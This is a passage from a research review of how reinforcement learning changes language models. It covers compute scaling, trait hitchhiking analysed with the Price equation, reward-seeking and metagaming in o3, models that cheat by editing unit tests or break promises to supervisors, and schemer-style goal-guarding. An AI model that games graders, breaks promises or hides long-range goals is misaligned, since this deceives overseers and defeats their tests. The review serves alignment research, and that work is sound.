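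A better-pretrained model therefore scores higher after the same amount of RL and improves faster during RL. The rate of improvement depends more on the number of pretraining tokens than on model size. In the fits, ten times as many tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Shen and colleagues tested the law by predicting each run from the others. The typical error was about 2 points, or 1 point if they supplied the model's actual pretraining loss. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for that model rose to almost 5 points, so the law is less dependable for models larger than those it was fitted to.

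#### Why RL's best share rises

Pretraining loss predicted performance after RL more closely as RL compute increased. The rank correlation between the two, which measures how well one ordering matches the other, strengthened from 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10^20.

Some of this increase may come from extrapolation. By the study's compute formula, even 5,000 steps of RL on the 20-million-parameter model would take less than 10^19 FLOP, so its scores at 10^20 FLOP must come from extending a fitted line to more than ten times the compute in the data. The correlation was already very high at lower amounts of compute, though, so the main finding doesn't depend on these scores.

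The best share of compute for RL nevertheless grew with total compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32% along the frontier of best scores at each level of total compute. When total compute was small, it was better to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL accomplished little with a weak starting model. As total compute grew, extra pretraining helped less and less, and RL became a better use of additional compute.

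These findings are compatible because the correlation shows which starting model will perform better after RL, while the best share of compute for RL depends on how much the next unit of compute would add at each stage. Compute for both stages can also grow at once. If a budget grows a hundredfold and RL's share rises from 5% to 32%, RL compute grows 640-fold and pretraining compute still grows about 72-fold.

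The exact shares are uncertain. Under the fitted law, the best share is about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model and 28% for the 680-million-parameter one, but a range of other divisions would perform almost as well. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models, because chess has a tiny vocabulary and moves that can be checked exactly.

The best division of compute also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. RL steadily raised the first-attempt score. It also raised pass@16 for the smallest model, but for the larger ones pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues. For those larger models, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did with the same compute. A developer who can check 16 answers might therefore devote a smaller share of compute to RL than one who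 needs the first answer to be right.

The longest runs of the 20-million-parameter model nearly leveled off, so Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings like those of Khatri and colleagues. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. So although the recipe can change the ceiling, the ceiling for a given recipe depends strongly on the starting model.

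#### What happens to individual moves

In chess, researchers can list every legal move and calculate how likely the model is to play it. Shen and colleagues did this before and after RL, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning for each position. They found three main kinds of change:

- *Amplification of preferred moves.* The correct move was already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely. This was the most common change on easy puzzles.
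- *Discovery of unlikely moves.* The correct move had a probability below 5%, and RL brought it into the top three. This became more common on harder puzzles.
- *Reinforcement of wrong moves.* The correct move stayed outside the top three, while RL strengthened the wrong move that the model already preferred. This also became more common on harder puzzles.

The last two changes can offset each other when the model gets many attempts, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly moved.

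Shen and colleagues tested whether uniform sharpening could explain these changes. They raised every move's pre-RL probability to the same power, much as power sampling does with whole answers, and compared the result with the RL-trained model. The fit was only moderate because RL sharpened the model's preferences on average, but by widely varying amounts across positions.

By the budget-based definition, RL is often reweighting moves that the model already makes rather than discovering new ones, since a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. But puzzles usually require several correct moves, and gains in the probability of each move multiply. The model finds a solution with three such moves about once in 15,600 attempts, or once in eight if RL raises each probability to 50%.

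Two details of the setup also affect how much can be attributed to RL. Shen and colleagues compared the RL-trained models with the fine-tuned ones, so a move that looks new may have been more common before fine-tuning. They also disclose that, during fine-tuning, they accidentally left out a setting that helps models handle longer inputs. In a comparison, including it improved the fine-tuned models, especially the small ones, so some of the early gains from RL may have come from repairing a weakness caused by the omission.

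RL also changed the models' reasoning. They considered a wider range of moves and predicted the opponent's replies better, but they didn't look further ahead. They still had trouble with lines of play longer than five moves.

### Evidence from mathematics and code

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints, then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning and RL on math problems. Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This supports using pretraining loss to predict performance after RL, but it doesn't show how the best share of RL compute changes with model size, because all the checkpoints came from a single model's pretraining run.

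Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found a similar relationship in programming. Cursor trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each an identical RL run. The versions that were better at predicting code earned higher rewards after RL. Three versions are too few to establish the shape of the relationship, but the model was much larger than any in the chess study.

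The same report provides evidence that large-scale RL need not narrow what a model can solve. As Composer 2 trained on realistic coding tasks, its average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. Cursor interprets this as a sign that RL widened the model's coverage of correct solutions and not only reweighted existing ones. This may be partly because Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, whereas Chen and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same problems caused much of the narrowing. However, both scores could also have risen because RL made rare solutions more common.

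The training between pretraining and RL can change how a model reasons even when it has little effect on the final score, and a scaling law for scores wouldn't capture that change. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chess in two ways. One version learned to name the best move immediately, and the other learned to write out a line of good moves. After RL, both played about equally well. But the version trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose, while the other version's reasoning was consistent with its moves.

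Models' ability to reason without writing down the steps seems to depend especially on pretraining. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This suggests that scaling up RL alone would improve unwritten reasoning less than written reasoning. But the finding is a correlation, so it doesn't rule out that RL could improve unwritten reasoning if developers rewarded it directly.

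### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

The experiments above measure performance on problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems also began to solve famous open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the computer-checked proof as correct. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

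No human-written text contained these solutions, so the systems can't have copied them from pretraining data. This refutes the simplest version of the view that RL adds nothing, in which a model can only reproduce what people have already written. A more careful version is still possible, because a base model can also combine familiar ideas in ways that appear nowhere in its training data. The proofs might be some of the base model's extremely rare outputs, which RL made more likely.

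At least three things could have contributed:

- Pretraining gives a model its knowledge of definitions, theorems and methods of proof.
- RL can make it more reliable at each step and better at noticing its mistakes.
- Search lets a system try many approaches and discard the ones that fail.

People contributed too. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

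Reliability and search can partly replace each other. In the earlier 100-step example, a model that got each step right 90% of the time almost never completed the task until training made each step more reliable. But if a checker examined every step and let the model retry, the model would finish without that training after about 111 single-step attempts. Real proofs are harder because a checker can confirm that a step is valid without showing whether it leads toward the theorem.

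Search alone is unlikely to explain all of the results. An AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and Terence Tao (2026) judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The system must have had some way of choosing promising candidates, which could have come from pretraining, RL or both.

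To separate the contributions of pretraining, RL and search, researchers could give the base model the same tools, human guidance and computing budget as the RL-trained model. If the base model found a proof with a few times as many attempts, RL would mainly have reduced the compute needed. If it failed even with thousands of times as many, the case that RL created a new ability would be much stronger, at least within that budget. Researchers could also run the RL-trained model without the search system to see how much it can do in a single attempt. Without a comparison to the base model, the proofs show only what the complete systems can do.

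## How traits that the reward does not target change in training

Developers use RL mainly to improve abilities, but it can also change dispositions that the reward does not target. Animal breeding has similar side effects. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the same effect in language models. If a trait tends to appear in outputs that earn high rewards, RL makes it more common even though the reward does not refer to it. The paper calls this "trait hitchhiking" and measures it with an equation from evolutionary biology.

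### The Price equation

A trait can be any property that researchers know how to score, such as whether an answer flatters the user. Let s be an output's score, which for flattery is 1 if the output flatters and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level is the average score over everything the model produces. One RL update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω:

ω = probability after the update / probability before the update

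The average of ω over the old model's outputs is exactly 1, because the probabilities add up to one both before and after. Averaging ω × s over the same outputs gives the new trait level, so

change in trait level = average(ω × s) − average(s)

Because average(ω) is 1, the right-hand side equals average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s), which is the covariance of ω and s. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait gain more probability than outputs without it.

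This assumes that each output keeps its score. If the update also changes the scores by Δs, there is an extra term:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + average(ω × Δs)

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The covariance is the selection term, and the other part is the transmission term. The transmission term is zero for any trait that researchers measure from the text alone, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the model, because the same text may produce different activations after an update.

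Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer to a question, and only correct answers earn reward. The average reward is 0.3, so correct answers have an advantage of 0.7 and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.3. Suppose also that the update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 plus its advantage.

| Answer | Before | ω | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 20% | 1.7 | 34% |
| Correct and plain | 10% | 1.7 | 17% |
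| Wrong and flattering | 20% | 0.7 | 14% |
| Wrong and plain | 50% | 0.7 | 35% |

Flattery rises from 40% to 48%, and the covariance is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. It rises even though the reward does not measure it, because two-thirds of the correct answers are flattering, compared with two-sevenths of the wrong ones. If 40% of each group were flattering, the level would stay at 40%.

The example also shows how far a trait can hitchhike. If training went on shifting probability from wrong answers to correct ones and did nothing else, flattery would level off at two-thirds, its share among the correct answers. A formula in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives the same result for any trait:

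share among correct outputs − share among all outputs = p(1 − p)Δ / success rate

Here p is the trait's level and Δ is how much more often outputs with the trait are correct. The optimal solution under a KL penalty has the same ceiling, because it keeps correct answers in their original proportions to one another. Real training can exceed this ceiling, because updates on other prompts may also favor flattery.

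A trait that no output shows has a score of zero everywhere, so its covariance with anything is zero and selection can't change it. Language models give every output some probability, so for them the limit applies to rare traits rather than absent ones. In the example above, a trait with a frequency of one in a million could gain at most 0.7 in a million from one update. Over a whole training run, the change can be much larger. If each update instead doubled the trait's frequency, it would pass 50% after 19 updates. But the trait has to appear in the rollouts first. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration therefore determines which motivations the reward evaluates.

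The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms alone, so it holds for every update, including one caused by training on unrelated prompts. For the same reason, it doesn't explain why an update favored a trait or predict what the next update will do. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting method for changes between checkpoints, and their experiments on language models test whether its terms can be estimated accurately from samples.

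### Tests on a toy policy and small language models

Soubki and colleagues began with a toy policy small enough to calculate everything exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning reward. Some actions also had a trait that didn't affect the reward. The researchers kept the reward the same in every setting but varied whether the trait was more common among high-quality or low-quality actions. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread in the first case and declined in the second.

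They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it.

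Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In models trained with less accurate hints, or none, hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price estimates, summed over 100 updates, came within 0.033 of the measured changes, on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which explains the split between 25% and 50%. A model that is unsure of the arithmetic gains by copying a hint that is right half the time, gains nothing from one that is right a quarter of the time, and loses from one that is right a tenth of the time. Following the hint probably spread because it was a shortcut to correct answers, which were rewarded, whereas Belyaev's foxes gained nothing from floppy ears. The toy policy is therefore the better demonstration of a trait that spreads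 without helping. The hint experiment is arguably more worrying, since rewarding correct answers led the model to follow bad advice.

Soubki and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to identify 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which they tracked during 20 steps of RL on grade-school math. Features that were initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of the change happened within three to five steps, though accuracy kept improving. The estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98. However, the researchers trained only the layers above the one they measured, which forced the transmission term to zero. Developers are unlikely to freeze half of a model in a real run, so the method still needs to be tested when the meaning of a feature can drift.

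### Predicting which traits will spread

A forecast needs some assumption about how ω depends on the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes that in each GRPO batch, a behavior's log-weight grows by

constant × π × average advantage

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behavior. Suppose its rewards are g standard deviations higher than those of the alternatives. The formula then implies that its log-odds grow in proportion to π(1 − π)g, so a behavior needs both an advantage and a reasonable starting rate. With the same g, one that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. If every update multiplied the odds by the same factor, it would take only 1.5 times as long.

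The report found that a model's behavior after supervised fine-tuning predicted its alignment-relevant behavior after RL, but that RL could greatly change how often those behaviors occurred. Starting rate and advantage together gave better predictions than starting rate alone. The comparison covered an unusually large number of post-training runs, 318. However, it compared predicted and actual gains on reward components that each targeted some principle, so it is better evidence about targeted behaviors than about traits the reward does not target.

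A trait's starting rate matters even when the final accuracy is the same. *PRIOR* (2026) fine-tuned three versions of a model on demonstrations with low, medium or high numbers of tool calls, then gave all three the same RL, which rewarded only the outcome.

| Tool calls in the demonstrations | Accuracy after RL | Answers that use a tool | Calls per answer that uses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 67.7% | 75.0% | 1.3 |
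| Medium | 67.7% | 20.8% | 3.0 |
| Many | 66.2% | 5.4% | 6.3 |

The version that had learned to make the most tool calls ended up using tools least often, but when it did use them, it still made the most calls. *PRIOR* suggests that RL tends to drop tool habits that don't match what makes an answer succeed. In terms of the Price equation, tool use covaried differently with the same reward in each version, because each version used tools differently. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the versions.

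Many of the traits a model has at the start of RL may come from supervised fine-tuning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three odd traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had been through fine-tuning but not RL: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model that wrote the fine-tuning examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. So if RL gave the teacher a trait, the student can start its own RL with that trait. Ordinary RL can also amplify a behavior that researchers have planted in a model at a very low rate.

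The remedy for a spreading trait depends on why it is spreading. In the flattery example, the grader might have an undetected bias toward flattery, flattery might happen to accompany correct answers in the fine-tuning data, or updates on other prompts might be increasing flattery on these ones. All three could produce the same covariance of 0.08, but the first would call for a better grader, the second for different demonstrations, and the third for a different mix of prompts.

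Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, who work at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several models and RL pipelines. They argue that designing interventions to address the root cause of a misaligned trait depends on identifying the pressures behind it. They also want to use measurements to settle questions about how traits spread, which researchers have so far debated mostly qualitatively.

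Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows an unwanted trait. In the flattery example, a penalty of one-third would keep flattery at exactly 40% in the next update, while accuracy would rise from 30% to about 48%, instead of 51% without the penalty. This loss of accuracy is small, but the penalty works only if developers know which trait to look for and can detect it reliably.

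### Reasoning about the grader

Attention to the reward process itself is a trait that could spread under many different rewards. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of the RL run behind o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. This part focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about graders or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt, such as hidden tests that might run after the model submits its code.

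Metagaming increased on both alignment tests and capability tests. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it hadn't trained on alignment scenarios. On the capability tests, the share in which it wrote that it might be in an alignment test stayed at zero. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because in one scenario, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

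More metagaming did not always mean worse behavior. In a scenario about a survey on power-seeking, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but showed no significant net change. Between the end of this stage and deployment, further training that included alignment training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log scenario but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. The drop in the log scenario could mean that the model reasoned less about oversight or that it wrote less of that reasoning down, so penalizing the written reasoning might hide metagaming without reducing it.

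A model can reason about its grader and still do what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behavior. It defines reward-seeking as how strongly a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt implied that a grader wanted an even one. A late checkpoint from the o3 run answered 4.

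Statements in a prompt make a poor test, because a capable model may recognize the setup and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a fictional world. In one version, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. In the other version, the preferences are reversed.
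2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each version. The documents described only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

If a model follows the grader, the two copies should use different styles, each matching its own grader's preference. Having the grader and the users prefer different styles rules out the possibility that the model adopts the grader's style because it assumes users like it too.

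Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from the o3 capabilities run, making 36 fine-tuned models from each. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew during RL, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

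The difference was larger on tasks that tested honesty. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

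The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest, which suggests that its good behavior depended on expecting a reward. A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. On short programming tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the original by 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned a wider tendency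 to please the grader as well as how to edit the tests.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary RL comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) ran a version of the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL may have been too limited to produce it, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their own documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that RLVR always produces reward-seeking.

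### Amplified or new

The o3 results look mostly like amplification. If 2% of a model's samples show suspicion of an alignment test, a set of 256 samples has a more than 99% chance of including at least one that does, so by the budget-based definition this behavior was already present at the start of the measured period. The early checkpoint in the promise experiment was also somewhat sensitive to the grader. But early checkpoints from an RL run are not base models, so RL or fine-tuning could have created these tendencies before the first measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b also leaned toward the grader, but it had already been through post-training, which could have created that tendency.

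Some details may be new. Early in the run, the model rarely used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to oversight outside the scenario. These words were in the base model's training data, but the base model may never have combined them into this kind of reasoning about its own training. To find out, researchers could sample the base model thousands of times on the same prompts and look for such reasoning.

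*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reward-seeking reasoning with behaviors that earn reward without reasoning about it. In this model, reward-seeking can dominate after training, however rare it is at the start, if the RL tasks are diverse enough.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each kind of task has its own useful habit, which appears in 1% of rollouts, while reasoning about the grader appears in only 0.01% but helps equally on every task. With ten kinds of task, each task-specific habit gets ten times as much reinforcement as reasoning about the grader, because it is 100 times as common but useful on only one task in ten. With 1,000 kinds of task, reasoning about the grader gets ten times as much reinforcement as any task-specific habit. The calculation assumes that reinforcement on one task carries over fully to every other task. In practice, reasoning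 that helps with hidden unit tests may not transfer to essay writing.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold. It trained agents with GRPO to switch to a different action after their own failures, which went against their prior. When too few groups of rollouts contained a success, the agents kept following their prior. When enough groups did, the agents learned to switch across different rules, because a success with any rule strengthened the same mechanism. The paper concludes that whether RL only sharpens existing behavior "is not a property of RL". It tested one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, so the exact threshold probably doesn't carry over to large models.

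It is unclear whether o3's reward-seeking helped it earn reward or only increased alongside behavior that did. Guessing what hidden tests check can help a model pass them, just as copying an accurate hint can help it answer correctly. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya found very little successful reward hacking in the part of the run they studied, so cheating can't have been the main benefit. When reward-seeking and good intentions lead to the same answers in training, the balance between them depends on which was more common at the start and which improves faster with practice.

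### Rewarding good traits

Traits can also spread in a direction that developers want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The conversations covered health, education, science, law and other fields, and put the model under pressure or gave it conflicting incentives. The researchers mixed a small amount of this data into an otherwise standard RL run, then compared the result with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute but without this data.

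The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice, mental health and other topics. If each benchmark were an independent coin toss, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a million tries. The benchmarks overlap, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Two further runs tested how far the traits carry over. A model whose beneficial-trait data covered only health also improved on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. A model whose data left out health and science still improved on health tests graded with physician-written criteria. One possible reason, based on Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, is that rewarding good conduct in one field strengthens a generally well-behaved character. RL need not have created any new behavior to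 produce these results, since a model that was already truthful some of the time could have become truthful more often.

Prompts that told the model with beneficial-trait training to play a harmful character also had less effect on it than on the comparison model, while prompts that asked for helpful health answers worked equally well on both. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On tests outside health, the model with beneficial-trait training then declined much less than a comparison model. But that comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might account for some of the difference.

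Højmark and colleagues' work exposes a weakness in the benchmarks. A model that had learned to please graders could score well on honesty tests by inferring that the grader rewards honesty, so better results on 44 benchmarks can't fully separate that model from an honest one. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards task completion over honesty, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty over task completion, then test whether both copies still keep their promises.

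## Whether goal horizons learned in pretraining survive heavier reinforcement learning

As in the example of the gold coins, a reward often can't distinguish between a goal that ends with the episode and one that reaches further. The horizon that a model brings from pretraining might therefore survive any amount of RL. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining gives a model a horizon prior, which makes some goal horizons more likely than others before RL begins.
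2. During training, a bounded goal, which stays within the episode, can earn the same reward as a long-range goal, which reaches beyond it.
3. RL preserves the odds between alternatives that earn the same reward.
4. The horizon prior therefore decides which kind of goal the model ends up with, however much RL the developer does.

Suppose pretraining makes bounded goals nine times as likely as long-range ones. If both earn the same reward, the odds still favor bounded goals 9 to 1 after 500 updates. But if each update multiplies the odds of long-range goals by 1.02, 500 updates multiply them by about 20,000, and long-range goals end up favored by about 2,200 to 1.

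| Advantage per update | Odds after 500 updates | Odds after 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 for bounded | 9 to 1 for bounded |
| 0.1% for long-range goals | 5.5 to 1 for bounded | 16 to 1 for long-range |
| 2% for long-range goals | 2,200 to 1 for long-range | 10^42 to 1 for long-range |
| 2% for bounded goals | 180,000 to 1 for bounded | 10^44 to 1 for bounded |

If each update changed a goal's share in proportion to its success rate, success rates of 51% and 50% would be enough for a 2% advantage. A real advantage would probably shrink as the model approached the maximum reward, so the largest numbers in the table are unrealistic. Still, the amount of RL makes no difference in the first row and a large one in the others. More RL matters if the two kinds of goal earn different rewards, if the odds drift for other reasons, or if training creates goals that the starting model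 didn't have.

### What a model learns about horizons from text

Pretraining text contains goals with time horizons of every length. A base model can continue the diary of a day trader or a letter from someone planting an oak forest, so its prior over goal horizons depends on which character it is prompted to write. The 9 to 1 ratio would describe one character in one kind of situation, such as an assistant working on a task.

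Marks and colleagues make a detailed case that the assistant's character comes from text. In their persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. This explains why models fine-tuned to slip security flaws into code also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider misbehavior doesn't appear, because writing the code is then following instructions.

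They also cite studies of model internals. One found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misalignment and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another found an internal direction that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

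In one example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal of a runaway AI in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded this goal. The example shows that long-range goals learned from text remain available after this later training. It doesn't show that they guide the model's ordinary behavior, since the opening phrase prompted the model to name a secret goal.

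None of this evidence measures goal horizons, and it is unclear whether pretraining text favors bounded or long-range goals for the assistant. Carlsmith notes that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each math problem might learn the goal of solving the problem, without a five-minute limit on that goal. But a goal can also be bounded without referring to time. For example, a model might care only that its answer is honest and be indifferent to what happens afterward.

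The way people write about AI could favor longer goal horizons. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that text usually refers to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one thing. Developers may strengthen this effect by training a consistent character before most of the RL. A model that learned to seek reward might then seek it for every copy with the same weights, including copies in later episodes.

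### When both kinds of goal earn the same reward

A model with a long-range goal earns less reward whenever it gives up something in the current episode for a later gain. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a math problem and spends them on a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century, because it calculates that this is more likely to get the problem solved. The letter earns no reward, so training makes such behavior less likely. Long-range goals and goals limited to the episode can earn equal rewards only if such trade-offs are rare or the model doesn't make them.

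Conflicts between reward in the current episode and reward in later ones may be rare in current RLVR, where each episode is usually a separate problem. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* predicts that they will become more common as developers train models to work together. For example, several copies of a model might share a codebase, each rewarded for its own part of the work. A copy that cared about later episodes might help the others even if this lowered its own reward. The post also discusses training in which a model earns a separate reward for honestly reporting any cheating on an earlier task. A model with a long-range goal might hide the cheating to stop developers from closing the loophole, and so lose the reward for honesty.

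Even a few such tasks could matter. Suppose they make up 5% of training, and long-range goals lead to 10% less reward on them but the same reward on everything else. The average disadvantage is then 0.5% per update, which multiplies the odds in favor of bounded goals by about 12 over 500 updates. A prior of 9 to 1 in favor of long-range goals would become odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favor of bounded ones. A developer who kept every episode separate would leave the prior unchanged.

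A model could also decline the trade-offs deliberately if it understood that training would change its goals. It might earn as much reward as possible now so that it could pursue its long-range goal later, which researchers call goal-guarding. This requires situational awareness: the model must know that it is in training and roughly how training works. Carlsmith therefore sees an opportunity early in training, before a model has situational awareness. Developers can offer it a choice between gold coins now and more gold coins later, and penalize it for waiting. Once it has situational awareness, a model that wants coins over all time might take the coins now to hide its goal.

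Training could in principle favor a long-range goal because the goal leads the model to seek high reward as a way to protect it from being changed. But gradient descent makes small changes, and each one would have to increase the reward. Extending a model's horizon from ten minutes to eleven gives it little new reason to protect its goals from training. Carlsmith compares creating a long-range goal this way to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting the strength of their synapses. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what small changes can achieve are unreliable when a model has so many parameters.

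*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) places these cases in a more general framework. It treats a motivation as a pattern inside the model that favors actions expected to bring about some result. Motivations gain influence when the actions they favor earn reward. At least three kinds can do as well as possible in training:

- A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward, or at something else closely tied to gaining influence over the model's behavior.
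- A *schemer* aims at a later result, such as long-term power, and seeks reward because it helps.
- A *mixture* of narrower motivations, each useful in some situations, can add up to the same behavior.

These motivations can have different horizons and still earn equal rewards, so other factors must determine which one a model develops. In the framework, these factors are "implicit priors", and pretraining is only one of them. Speed favors bounded goals, because reasoning about a distant goal takes time and often leads to the same action. The number of possible goals may favor schemers, because very many long-term goals would lead a model to seek reward.

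A model's goals can also have a horizon between the end of the episode and the distant future. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a model that seeks influence over what the AI does in deployment. Such a model's goals extend beyond the current episode, but typically only to the end of the deployment, whereas a schemer's goals may concern outcomes decades away.

Goal horizons matter in what researchers call an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model a large reward for bad behavior. A model whose only goal is reward in the current episode should accept, even if it can predict that developers will then retrain it, while a model whose goal is to reach deployment should refuse. If developers reject models that accept, they select for longer horizons, even though the training reward never does. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of models that seek reward only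 within the episode, and testing removes 80% of those models but only 20% of the ones with longer horizons. The odds fall to 2.25 to 1. Testing doesn't select against bounded goals that developers want, such as answering honestly, because a model with those goals would pass.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* weighs many of these considerations for reward-seeking models that developers might deploy soon. It gives a 55% chance that such a model seeks reward only within the episode, a 25% chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode and protects its goals, and a 20% chance that it seeks reward beyond the episode without protecting them. These tentative estimates imply odds of only about 1.2 to 1 that the model's goals are limited to the episode after training.

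### Why equal reward may not preserve the odds

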